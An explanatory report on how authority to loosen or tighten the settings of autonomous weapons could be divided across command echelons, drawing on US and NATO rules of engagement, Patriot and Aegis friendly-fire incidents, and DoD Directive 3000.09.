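# Who may change the engagement settings of autonomous weapons: software permissions modelled on withheld rules of engagement

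## What does it mean to withhold an engagement authority?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without any further human decision. What it may attack depends partly on its settings, the software values that people enter beforehand, such as the area in which it may fire or the types of target it may fire at. Loosening a setting allows engagements that it previously ruled out, and tightening it does the reverse. Someone has to decide who may make each kind of change, such as the crew beside the weapon, a general several hundred kilometres away, or a minister.

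Armed forces have long had to settle the same question for human soldiers, mainly through rules of engagement (ROE), the orders from competent military authority on when, where and how forces may use force. The commander on the spot holds some permissions, but a senior commander or defence minister withholds others, which a unit must request. Software permissions could follow the same division, so that a unit could tighten its weapon's settings at will but loosen them only as far as a higher authority allowed. Little published work draws this comparison directly. The documents discussed below concern orders to people, and although that practice is well documented, applying it to software is inference.

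### Permission without an order to fire

US doctrine defines rules of engagement (ROE) as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement" with other forces. The definition appears in *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the 2020 *Operational Law Handbook* for US military lawyers. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper by trainers who observe US headquarters at work, recommends reading the misleading word "will" as "are authorized to", because ROE limit the force a commander may use but leave the commander to decide whether to use it. Even under very permissive rules, the right decision may be to hold fire. Commanders guide that decision with further instructions, such as the tactical directives that told units in Iraq and Afghanistan what they should do within the limits of the ROE.

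Lawyers help to write ROE, but only some of the content comes from law. A government may put a lawful target or weapon off limits because it fears escalation or wants to influence opinion abroad, and *Rules of Engagement* lists both motives among the ordinary reasons for a restriction. The same chapter warns drafters to keep tactics and safety procedures out of ROE. Phase lines and control points on a map belong elsewhere in the operations order, and the safety steps before firing a weapon belong in a unit's standing procedures. A weapon's software could easily store all of these as settings, but only some of them would be ROE matters.

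An echelon is a level in the chain of command. In the United States, the chain for operations runs from the President and the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. Each combatant commander leads a command, such as US Southern Command, that directs US forces in a region or for a particular function. The commanders of joint task forces, which are typically formed for one operation, come next, followed by the brigades, battalions and batteries.

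US doctrine does not define "authority", although commanders use the word constantly. Joint Staff J7 defines it as "the power to perform some act or take some action". A withheld authority is a power to permit some use of force that a higher commander keeps instead of delegating. A lower commander may use a delegated authority without asking, until someone above withholds it. The higher commander chooses whether to withhold an authority and can reverse that choice the next day, but a combatant commander cannot delegate the overall command authority that comes with the post. Where commanders do have a choice, the J7 trainers see a trade-off, because lower approval levels speed up decisions but carry some risk. They recommend that staffs keep a matrix, much like a software permissions table, showing which commander may approve what.

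### The US standing rules and the exception for self-defence

An instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, sets out the US system in detail (CJCSI 3121.01B, 13 June 2005). It contains the standing rules of engagement, which apply to US operations outside US territory and can be supplemented with mission-specific measures. Most of the enclosures are marked secret or confidential. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with large parts removed, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

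It is unclear whether the instruction is still in force in late 2026. A note on its cover lists it as current in June 2008, and *Rules of Engagement* treated it as the latest version in 2020. The covering letter to the 2023 release neither confirms nor rules out a successor. Any successor would probably be largely classified, so the public could have missed a change in the numbering. It is safest to read the structure described here as US practice from 2005 to at least 2020.

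The standing rules distinguish force used for mission accomplishment from force used in unit self-defence. Force for mission accomplishment, such as destroying a radar site or stopping a ship, depends on authority that superiors can grant, limit or withhold. Unit self-defence is the right and duty of a US unit commander to defend the unit and other US forces in the vicinity. Under the Department of Defense text, unit commanders "always retain" this right and duty, so restrictions on the mission do not limit it.

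Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right of self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. It also includes force used directly to impede the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. Commanders at any level may use the facts they have at the time to judge whether force is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean "immediate". Forces should give a warning if time and circumstances permit. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues, and the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

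The exception protects only the unit commander's decision, and the same commander may limit the self-defence of individual soldiers in the unit. It does not cover collective self-defence, meaning the defence of designated foreign forces, foreign nationals and their property, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise. The instruction also restricts who may declare a force hostile, but the Department of Defense removed that paragraph before release. Until a force is declared hostile, a unit must observe a hostile act or hostile intent before attacking. After the declaration, the unit may attack members of the force on sight, unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

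*Rules of Engagement* states that the line between acting for the mission and acting in self-defence is not always clear, and that it can shift with the level of command and the circumstances on the ground. This is a problem for a software lock, which would have to treat the two differently. Whether a machine may act in self-defence at all is a further problem, and it is most serious when a unit has lost contact with its superiors.

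### Three tiers of measures

Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission through supplemental measures, numbered items that each permit or restrict a particular action. Enclosure I of the instruction sorts the measures into tiers by who may put them into effect. The text of most measures is secret, but a few can be read because they also appear in unclassified passages or in the sample messages.

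| Measures | Who may put them into effect | Who may withhold that power | Legible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense | Does not arise | 009: protecting and evacuating designated third-country nationals. 023: letting combatant commanders approve products for psychological operations |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders | The Secretary of Defense | 110: using riot control agents |
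| 200 upward | Subordinate commanders | Any higher authority | 257: keeping a stated distance from a coast |

Under measure 023, the Secretary authorizes a lower commander to give approval, so delegation is itself a numbered measure that somebody has to activate. Numbers 024 to 099 in the top tier are spares for measures not yet on the list. A Secretary could in principle use one for an autonomous weapon, although nothing in the released text suggests that anyone has.

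The instruction is inconsistent about the ranges. Its main text has only two groups: 001–099, which need the Secretary's approval, and 100–599, which commanders use to limit the use of force. Enclosure I separates out 100–199 for the combatant commanders, and Enclosure J, on developing ROE, also treats 001–199 as needing approval from a combatant commander or above. The enclosures are the better guide. A sample message in the Department of Defense release is a request to a combatant commander for authority under measure 110, which would make little sense if 110 were a limit that units could place on themselves.

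### Loosening from above, tightening from below

The standing rules are permissive by design. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic available, unless it needs approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander, or an approved measure restricts it. Commanders therefore need no numbered measure for everyday actions. *Rules of Engagement* explains that measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander generally permit something otherwise off limits, whereas measures in the lower tier, which are delegated to subordinate commanders, restrict something otherwise allowed. The chapter calls the delegated measures "all restrictive in nature", which slightly overstates the case, since Enclosure I also lets commanders use a measure to confirm that an action is allowed where the position is unclear.

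The chapter gives the example of unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery or mortar fire at a place that no observer on the firing side can see. A joint task force commander receives ROE from the combatant commander, finds no restriction on such fire, and wants one. The task force commander can add it without permission by including the supplemental measure that restricts such fire in the ROE message to the units below. In effect, this turns a delegated authority into a withheld one. A battery that could have fired unobserved the day before now cannot, and the task force holds the power to lift the restriction.

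Every commander's rules must also comply with those of the commanders above. Each echelon therefore chooses within the range that the next one up allows, and can pass down the same range or a narrower one. This looks like the easiest feature of the US system to reproduce in software, where a limit would be the loosest value of a setting that a higher echelon lets those below it choose.

US commanders who restrict ROE that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. This duty applies to restrictions at all levels. In urgent cases, commanders notify the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time. The released text of the instruction includes no reason for the duty, but a likely one is that a Secretary who has approved an action would otherwise go on assuming that the force can carry it out. Combatant commanders must also report when they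 loosen the rules, by notifying the Secretary of every supplemental measure that did not need the Secretary's approval.

Subordinates are not always free to tighten the rules. According to *Rules of Engagement*, commanders sometimes restrict the ability of lower levels "to modify, change, or restrict ROE". The effect of withholding a measure depends on which measure it is. Withholding measure 110 keeps riot control agents out of use, while withholding a measure from the 200s in most cases stops a subordinate from imposing a restriction. A superior might want that where one unit's caution would expose its neighbours, though this motive is a guess. US practice normally leaves tightening to subordinates but allows exceptions, which someone designing locks for an autonomous weapon could miss by assuming that tightening is harmless and can always stay with the crew.

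### A request and its answer

The sample request for riot control agents shows how a unit asks for more authority, and how senior an officer has to answer even a modest request. A fictional task force, Romeo, faces a high rate of indiscriminate crime in its area. Citing measure 110, its commander asks the head of US Joint Forces Command for authority to use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect the task force's people and facilities. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman and the other combatant commands receive copies.

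Control over a weapon evidently does not depend only on how dangerous it is. Under the Department of Defense text, units on domestic support missions, where separate standing rules for the use of force apply, may use issued pepper spray and CS gas in operations other than war without a request of this kind. The same canister needs a combatant commander's approval in one setting but not the other. By analogy, a software lock that ranked weapon functions by lethality alone would miss much of what ROE protect.

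Staff do much of the work before they send the request. Enclosure J advises commanders to form an ROE planning cell, which the operations officer runs with help from the military lawyer. While comparing possible courses of action, the staff looks for rules that a higher headquarters normally keeps but that the plan would need at a lower level. It also considers what would happen to each plan if permission did not come. The lawyers' handbook advises the unit to justify its request carefully, because officers at higher headquarters have already given the existing rules much thought. An unforeseen mission is a good justification. Requests for measures that need approval from the President or the Secretary should be rare.

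The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone who can approve it. *Rules of Engagement* notes that intermediate commands may disapprove a request, so a division can reject a brigade's request without the approving commander ever considering it. A lawyer at a higher headquarters may also find the request unnecessary because the existing ROE already grant the authority. The chapter therefore urges military lawyers to stay in close touch with their counterparts at higher headquarters, so that they can win approval in close cases and avoid pursuing requests that have no chance.

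The process can be too slow. Joint Staff J7 reports instances in which ROE lagged behind the needs of an operation, potentially putting the mission and the force at risk, and it recommends seeking measures before a crisis begins. A common example is riot control agents, which units often need early but which usually take longer to approve, distribute and train for. The paper bases this on trainers' experience and gives no figures.

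An approval comes back as a message with a serial number. Every headquarters numbers its requests and its approvals separately. In the instruction's example, a combatant commander answers one unit's Request Serial One with Approval Serial Five, then another unit's Request Serial Three with Approval Serial Six. Each approval cites the request it answers, so a reader can trace any permission to the unit that asked for it and the commander who granted it. Enclosure J requires staffs to catalogue all requests and approvals and to make sure the whole force uses only the latest serial.

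Two sample messages show why the latest serial matters. Two fictional US allies, Purple and Yellow, are in a border conflict, and in Serial One US Southern Command orders its forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. By Serial Two the fighting has died down, but a third country, Orange, may try to restart it. US forces must now keep Orange's combatants under visual surveillance and warn off intruders by all means short of armed force, and the 50-mile limit no longer applies. Obsolete permissions are the more obvious danger, but a ship that missed Serial Two would still be following an obsolete restriction that might well stop it from doing its new job.

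Keeping everyone current takes manual effort. *Rules of Engagement* says ROE are quite fluid in the first days of an operation and advises lawyers to search the message traffic periodically for changes they have missed. Soldiers usually carry a pocket card with an unclassified summary of the rules. The chapter suggests printing new cards in a different colour and destroying the old ones when the rules change, or putting an "as of" date on every card. Version numbers on a weapon's settings could serve the same purpose if the update reaches the weapon.

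### The Sanremo Handbook and NATO

The permissive default is an American choice. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) starts from the opposite default. It is an unclassified reference for any nation's use, drafted by officers from the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia with a retired US Navy captain, and it does not represent the official view of any government. Under its method, if the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to take it, except in individual and unit self-defence. Navigation and overflight rights are an exception and need no rule unless someone wants to restrict them. For example, a battery under the US default may use unobserved indirect fire until a commander restricts it, whereas under the Sanremo method it may not use such fire for the mission until a commander issues a rule that allows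 it.

The handbook also lets a drafter withhold a rule by adding a line stating that it is "retained by" a named level of authority, such as the force commander. Units can then see the rule but may use it only after that commander's specific approval, which can cover a single case or a stated period, area or mission. Commanders lower down may restrict the rules they receive but may never authorise their forces to exceed them. Of the arrangements discussed here, this comes closest to a locked setting, which the unit operating the weapon cannot loosen by itself. The restrictive default probably also suits an autonomous weapon better than the US default, which relies on a commander's judgement in cases the rules leave open. Software that meets an unlisted case has no such judgement to fall back on.

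Cole and colleagues record more disagreement about self-defence than a reader of the US rules would expect. Some nations treat unit self-defence as both a right and an obligation, others treat it only as a right, and some allow higher authority to limit it by order. The protection US commanders have is national policy, so a software lock designed around it would not suit every ally.

In a NATO operation, a unit may take its permissions from two sources. Forces in a NATO-led mission, such as the former International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan, usually serve under a multinational commander, but each nation brings its own caveats, and Joint Staff J7 thinks coalition partners are unlikely to agree on a single set of ROE without them. Cole and colleagues also accept this and mainly ask that nations tell the force commander about their differences. For US troops under such a commander,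 the Department of Defense text requires an order from the Secretary before the multinational ROE govern their mission. If those ROE appear inconsistent with the US right of self-defence, the troops refer the question up the US chain of command and keep operating under US ROE until they have an answer. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon on loan to a NATO force could need two approvals before anyone loosened a setting, one from the force commander and one from the country that owns it.

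## How do air-defence systems already divide settings between commanders and crews?

Crews of air-defence weapons have worked with engagement settings for decades, because aircraft and missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission before each shot. The US military began to automate its air defences soon after 1945, first in response to kamikaze raids and then to the threat of atomic air attack, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships can both select and engage targets under defined conditions, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI. How their crews and commanders share control is documented, at least in outline, but any lesson for locks on newer autonomous weapons is inference.

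### Hold, tight and free

The broadest of these controls is the weapons control status, an order that sets how sure an air-defence unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, defines the three statuses. The Blaze reprinted it in 2026 and named the author as Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank.

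Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly. Tight and free differ mainly in what happens to an unidentified aircraft. A friendly jet with a broken radio transponder should be safe from a unit under weapons tight, but a unit under weapons free may shoot it down.

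A commander sets the status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and can give different units different statuses. Thibeau does not specify how senior that commander must be, or whether a unit may move to a stricter status without permission. If statuses follow the general US pattern for ROE, a unit could usually move from free to tight by itself but would need permission to return to free.

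A weapons control status is an order to people, so before a machine can apply it, someone has to translate "positively identified as hostile" into things that a radar and a computer can measure. That translation can matter more than the status.

### Patriot's modes and levels of command

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an unusually frank account of how the US Army automated Patriot, by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

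Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the software does.

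When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to make each decision. The mode appeared to succeed, and the Army came to rely on it despite Hawley's warnings in 1992.

Three levels of command share control of Patriot missiles. The crew in a battery's engagement control station decides whether to launch. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force controlling authority must approve engagements, because Patriot units operate under Air Force control. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, a battery could fire in self-defence without this approval.

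The software also needs criteria for classifying what it detects. For missiles, these include the flight profile and the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It is unclear who could have changed these criteria in the field in 2003.

### The losses of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot batteries in that war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one.

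The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence accident summary says the track gave no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and met all the classification criteria. The crew fired, following their rules of engagement for self-defence.

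Those criteria were too broad. According to the ministry's text, as a forum user quotes it in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to possess. Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria were one of several contributory factors, along with ROE that were "not sufficiently robust" and the failure of the Tornado's IFF.

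The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. It could engage ballistic missiles and, only in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. The software determined what counted as an anti-radiation missile, and its criteria were broad enough to include a friendly jet, so the permission covered the jet without anyone loosening the ROE. A lock on target types that left the classification criteria unchanged would not have prevented this, because "anti-radiation missile" would have been an allowed type.

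After the Tornado loss, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. This in effect added a lock, because the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before each engagement. The F/A-18 was lost while the order was in force.

Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

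The two losses involved different mixtures of faults:

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Software took an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile | Software took radar interference for a ballistic missile |
| Settings | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Automatic mode stayed on when launchers returned to ready |
| Training | Newly trained crew | The director did not know, or forgot, that ready meant fire |
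| Communication | Parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit | An order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire |

The details of the Tornado crew's training and equipment come from FlightGlobal. A second report, FlightGlobal (2004), describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", which apparently means it was working without its normal links to other units. This is different from Patriot's automatic firing mode. According to the ministry's summary, the battery's crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic operation, so it is unclear how much the crew decided for themselves.

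The F/A-18 case is more useful for designing locks. A senior person controlled the launchers' status, but its effect depended on the firing mode at the batteries, so either setting could look safe on its own. Whoever unlocks one setting therefore needs to see the others, and ideally the screen would show the result in plain terms, such as "this will fire at the current track".

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since crews had followed their training, which taught them to trust the software. The Defense Science Board also criticised this reliance. It described an operating protocol that was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but the war had nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The Science Board recommended more operator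 oversight and control, repairs to IFF, and better sharing of information between air-defence systems.

Giving the crew more control may not help much by itself. According to Hawley, people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. By 2017 the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software, but it had not substantially lengthened training. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

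### How the Air Force withheld authority

Hawley reports that, after the second loss, the Air Force denied Patriot units any authority to engage, even in self-defence, unless the controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This was stricter than weapons hold, which permits self-defence. It is also hard to reconcile with the US rule that unit commanders always retain the right to defend their units, though the released text of that rule dates from 2005. The batteries may have kept that right in principle and lost only the use of their missiles to exercise it.

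The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval to fire. Hawley judged that the restriction in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot did not need to stop any more ballistic missiles during the war, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

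In this documented case, a higher command withdrew a delegated authority by order after a failure, without changing the broad criteria or the all-or-nothing mode. Tighter criteria might have protected aircraft like the Tornado while weakening missile defence less, but they probably would not have protected the F/A-18, which the system never classified as an aircraft.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

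Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, allows finer control than Patriot's two modes. The radar detects an object, and the computer builds a track, a running record of its position, speed, height and bearing. The system then compares the track with doctrine statements, which are rules of the form "if a track meets these conditions, respond in this way". A hypothetical statement might cover any track that approaches from a certain bearing, below a certain height and above a certain speed, and has not been identified as friendly. The response might be to alert an operator, recommend an engagement, or fire without waiting for approval.

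According to general accounts of Aegis, the crew prepares these doctrine statements in advance and the captain approves the ones in use. The accounts also describe a key-operated fire inhibit switch that can stop a launch regardless of the software's commands. Such accounts are weaker evidence than a Navy manual, and arrangements may differ between ships and software versions. If they are right, a doctrine statement is a form of pre-delegation, in which the captain decides the response before the target appears and permits its use if stated conditions arise.

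Retired Navy captain Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes another control in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile shot, the ship automatically sends a challenge in Mode V, an encoded form of identification friend or foe (IFF). If the target gives a valid reply, the system will not let the crew fire at it, much like a locked setting. This check protects an aircraft only if the reply reaches the right computer.

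The crew also configures the radar, and a mistake there can make every later control ineffective. A U.S. Naval Institute article leaves open whether the destroyer USS Nitze failed to detect cruise missiles because its crew had set up the radar wrongly or because its captain had not properly explained the threat. According to the article, an incorrectly programmed radar will miss real targets. Permission to change the radar's configuration is therefore partly a matter of engagement authority, although it does not include permission to fire.

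Above the level of the individual ship, the Navy uses what Eyer calls "command by negation". A subordinate commander acts without asking permission, while the strike group commander watches and can overrule any action. The Air Force rule for Patriot after 2003 instead required a superior to approve each engagement first. Command by negation is faster, but it depends on the superior noticing a mistake in time.

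### The USS Gettysburg investigation

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier's strike group.

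The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 and, in a summary, blamed a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the strike group (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. It had also taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that preceded the attack, even though it was responsible for the group's air defence.

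The ship's IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also suffered repeated faults. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and that the system showed the two jets as "unknown". The watch team did not know that IFF was not working. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but mostly blamed the captain's decision to fire.

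None of these published findings identifies a fault in the ship's settings or in who controlled them. They describe a captain's decision to shoot, and do not attribute the launch to an automatic doctrine statement. A senior Navy officer told reporters about defects in the Aegis software, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million on corrections. These defects were in the code rather than in settings a commander had chosen, so restricting access to the settings would not have removed them. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, and those could include a finding about settings.

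Eyer's account, which he wrote before the release and based on his own sources, is more specific. He claims that the software had been delaying three kinds of message: aircraft positions from Link 16, reports from electronic warfare operators, and Mode V replies. He also says that nobody had told the ship's crew about these faults, and that one operator identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. If Eyer is right, the block on firing at friendly aircraft gave no protection because it let an engagement continue when no reply arrived. A safer design might make the loosest settings unavailable whenever IFF is faulty, though a crew under missile attack would then lose those settings when they most wanted them.

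Command by negation also failed, although a higher echelon had the power to stop the ship throughout. Air Force Times reports that after the first sign of trouble, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier knew the aircraft was friendly and said so over the air-defence radio, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

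Two incidents in Kuwait in 2026 provide little information about settings so far. Three US F-15Es were lost early in the war with Iran, all to friendly fire, according to Congressional Research Service data reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. A preliminary inquiry then pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. If that is correct, the case concerns a pilot's decision more than a ground battery's software.

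In the other incident, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command centre. An Army investigation found that the drone had evaded the defences, as MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) reports. The Army's report is heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, and the main finding does not show whether any setting contributed.

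### A proposal to use the statuses for autonomous weapons

Thibeau argues that the US military already has the framework it needs for autonomous weapons. He proposes new doctrine under which the responsible commander would set a weapons control status for each autonomous system. The permitted status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from non-targets in that environment, and the most permissive statuses would be reserved for places where telling them apart is "genuinely simple". The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the proposal.

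Thibeau's two examples are the Taiwan Strait and central Tehran. In a declared conflict zone at sea with little civilian traffic, he would accept weapons tight or weapons free against warships. In a crowded city, he would require weapons hold, with a person authorising each engagement. The idea is attractive in practice because commanders know the terms and investigators can trace the choice of status to a named person. Tying the permitted status to the environment would also limit what lower echelons could choose. Someone would still have to decide how difficult a given environment is, and Thibeau does not say who.

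The larger difficulty is that a status sets how certain an identification must be but does not provide the means of making it, which is a separate technical problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a report for the US Congress on friendly fire, distinguishes question-and-answer systems such as IFF from "noncooperative" methods, which identify a target without its help. A commander's order of weapons tight achieves little if the software's test for "hostile" is poor. The Tornado had met all the software's criteria for a hostile missile, so weapons tight would probably not have saved it.

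Weapons hold might not have saved it either. Thibeau describes hold in Tehran as requiring human authorisation for every engagement, but his definition also allows self-defence, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Anyone who programmed hold into an autonomous weapon would have to decide whether to include that exception. The exception would let the weapon fire whenever its software mistakenly detected an attack on the weapon, but omitting it would make the setting stricter than the order soldiers know as hold.

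Thibeau's test of the environment also gives too little weight to friendly forces. He judges difficulty mainly by the presence of civilians, but the victims in 2003 and 2024 were allied or US aircrew. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft sorties to enemy ballistic missile engagements in Iraq at 4,000 to one. The cruiser Gettysburg was at sea, where Thibeau expects identification to be easiest, although his example concerns ships and Gettysburg was firing at aircraft. According to Eyer, the strike group was under orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which matches the definition of weapons free. Because IFF was failing, that order put the group's own jets at risk.

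Accountability is harder to assign than the proposal suggests. Thibeau would hold the commander who sets a status responsible for its consequences. That works if the commander understands what the weapon will do under each status, which requires knowing which classification criteria are loaded, whether IFF is working, and which other settings could turn a precaution into a launch. The people who write the criteria and approve the software would need to answer for those choices separately, but the proposal gives them no role.

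## Which settings of an autonomous weapon should a field unit be able to change?

An autonomous weapon may have many separate settings, unlike a weapons control status, which is a single order, so a field unit could sensibly control some settings and not others. As a starting point, the unit could tighten nearly all of them freely and loosen them up to limits set by higher command. Some of those limits would rest on tests or legal reviews that no field commander can replace. US policy supports parts of this scheme but does not assign control of each setting to a particular echelon, so the scheme itself is inference.

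It helps to have one weapon in mind. Suppose that an army battery operates loitering munitions, which are small armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target, and uses them against vehicles. The main settings would be:

- Target types: the classes of object that the munition may attack, such as tanks, or tanks and supply trucks.
- Area: the boundary within which it may attack, minus any places ruled out inside it, such as a hospital and the streets around it.
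- Duration: how long after activation it may go on attacking.
- Identification threshold: how closely an object must match a target type before the munition treats it as one. Software often expresses the match as a score between 0 and 1, and lowering the required score loosens the setting.
- Expected civilian harm: the highest estimate of civilian deaths and injuries at which an attack may still go ahead. Staff at a headquarters would probably make the estimate, since a small drone sees too little to do it well.
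- Number of engagements: how many attacks the battery's munitions may make before they must wait for a person.
- Human confirmation: whether a person must approve each attack, can only stop one, or has no part after activation.
- Behaviour when contact is lost: whether the munition carries on, stops attacking, flies home or destroys itself if the radio link fails.

Two settings that each look cautious can be dangerous together, as with the launcher status and firing mode in the Patriot case. A stretch of road with no civilians on it now may well stay empty for ten minutes, but probably not for ten hours, so whoever sets the limit on area needs to know how long the weapon will be active.

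### Three reasons for a lock

The simplest reason is that a superior has withheld the authority. The munition can attack supply trucks, but the brigade commander has forbidden it. The commander can reverse that decision with a message, without changing the weapon.

A lock can also mark the limit of what testers and lawyers have examined. If they have tried the munition only against vehicles in open desert, even a general who wants to use it in a town needs new tests or a new legal review, which may take weeks. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, explains why software makes this harder. Traditional reviews dealt with relatively static software that behaved the same way throughout a weapon's service, but reviewers of autonomous weapons need evidence that the software will stay predictable as it changes.

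Finally, some changes would endanger the operators. A munition normally has to fly a certain distance from its launcher before it arms itself. Shortening that distance might help against an enemy close by, but it could also kill the crew. The US military lawyers' handbook keeps safety steps and tactics out of ROE, and the same separation would suit software. Weapons safety staff would control the arming distance, and a unit could not change it through an ROE request. The battery would control tactical choices, such as the search pattern, except those that affect identification, such as a search height from which the camera image is worse than any the testers used.

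If the screen shows only the word "locked", people will confuse these reasons. A commander who is used to releasing withheld authorities might open a limit that came from testing, thinking a predecessor had set it only out of caution. The screen should therefore show why each setting is locked and who can release it. Some settings would need two locks, for instance where a commander allows the weapon to be used in only part of the area for which it has passed its tests.

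A recent US memorandum on counter-drone weapons also separates a commander's permission to use a weapon from the safety review of its configuration. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a system that has been through a weapons safety review does not need another if its configuration and use stay the same, unless a significant change brings a new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports a November 2026 reissue of what appears to be the same memorandum, so the details may have changed.

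### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, annotates the updated text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes that the Department can no longer field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both.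 The directive sets no maximum for either, however, and does not specify whether a battery or a theatre commander chooses the values.

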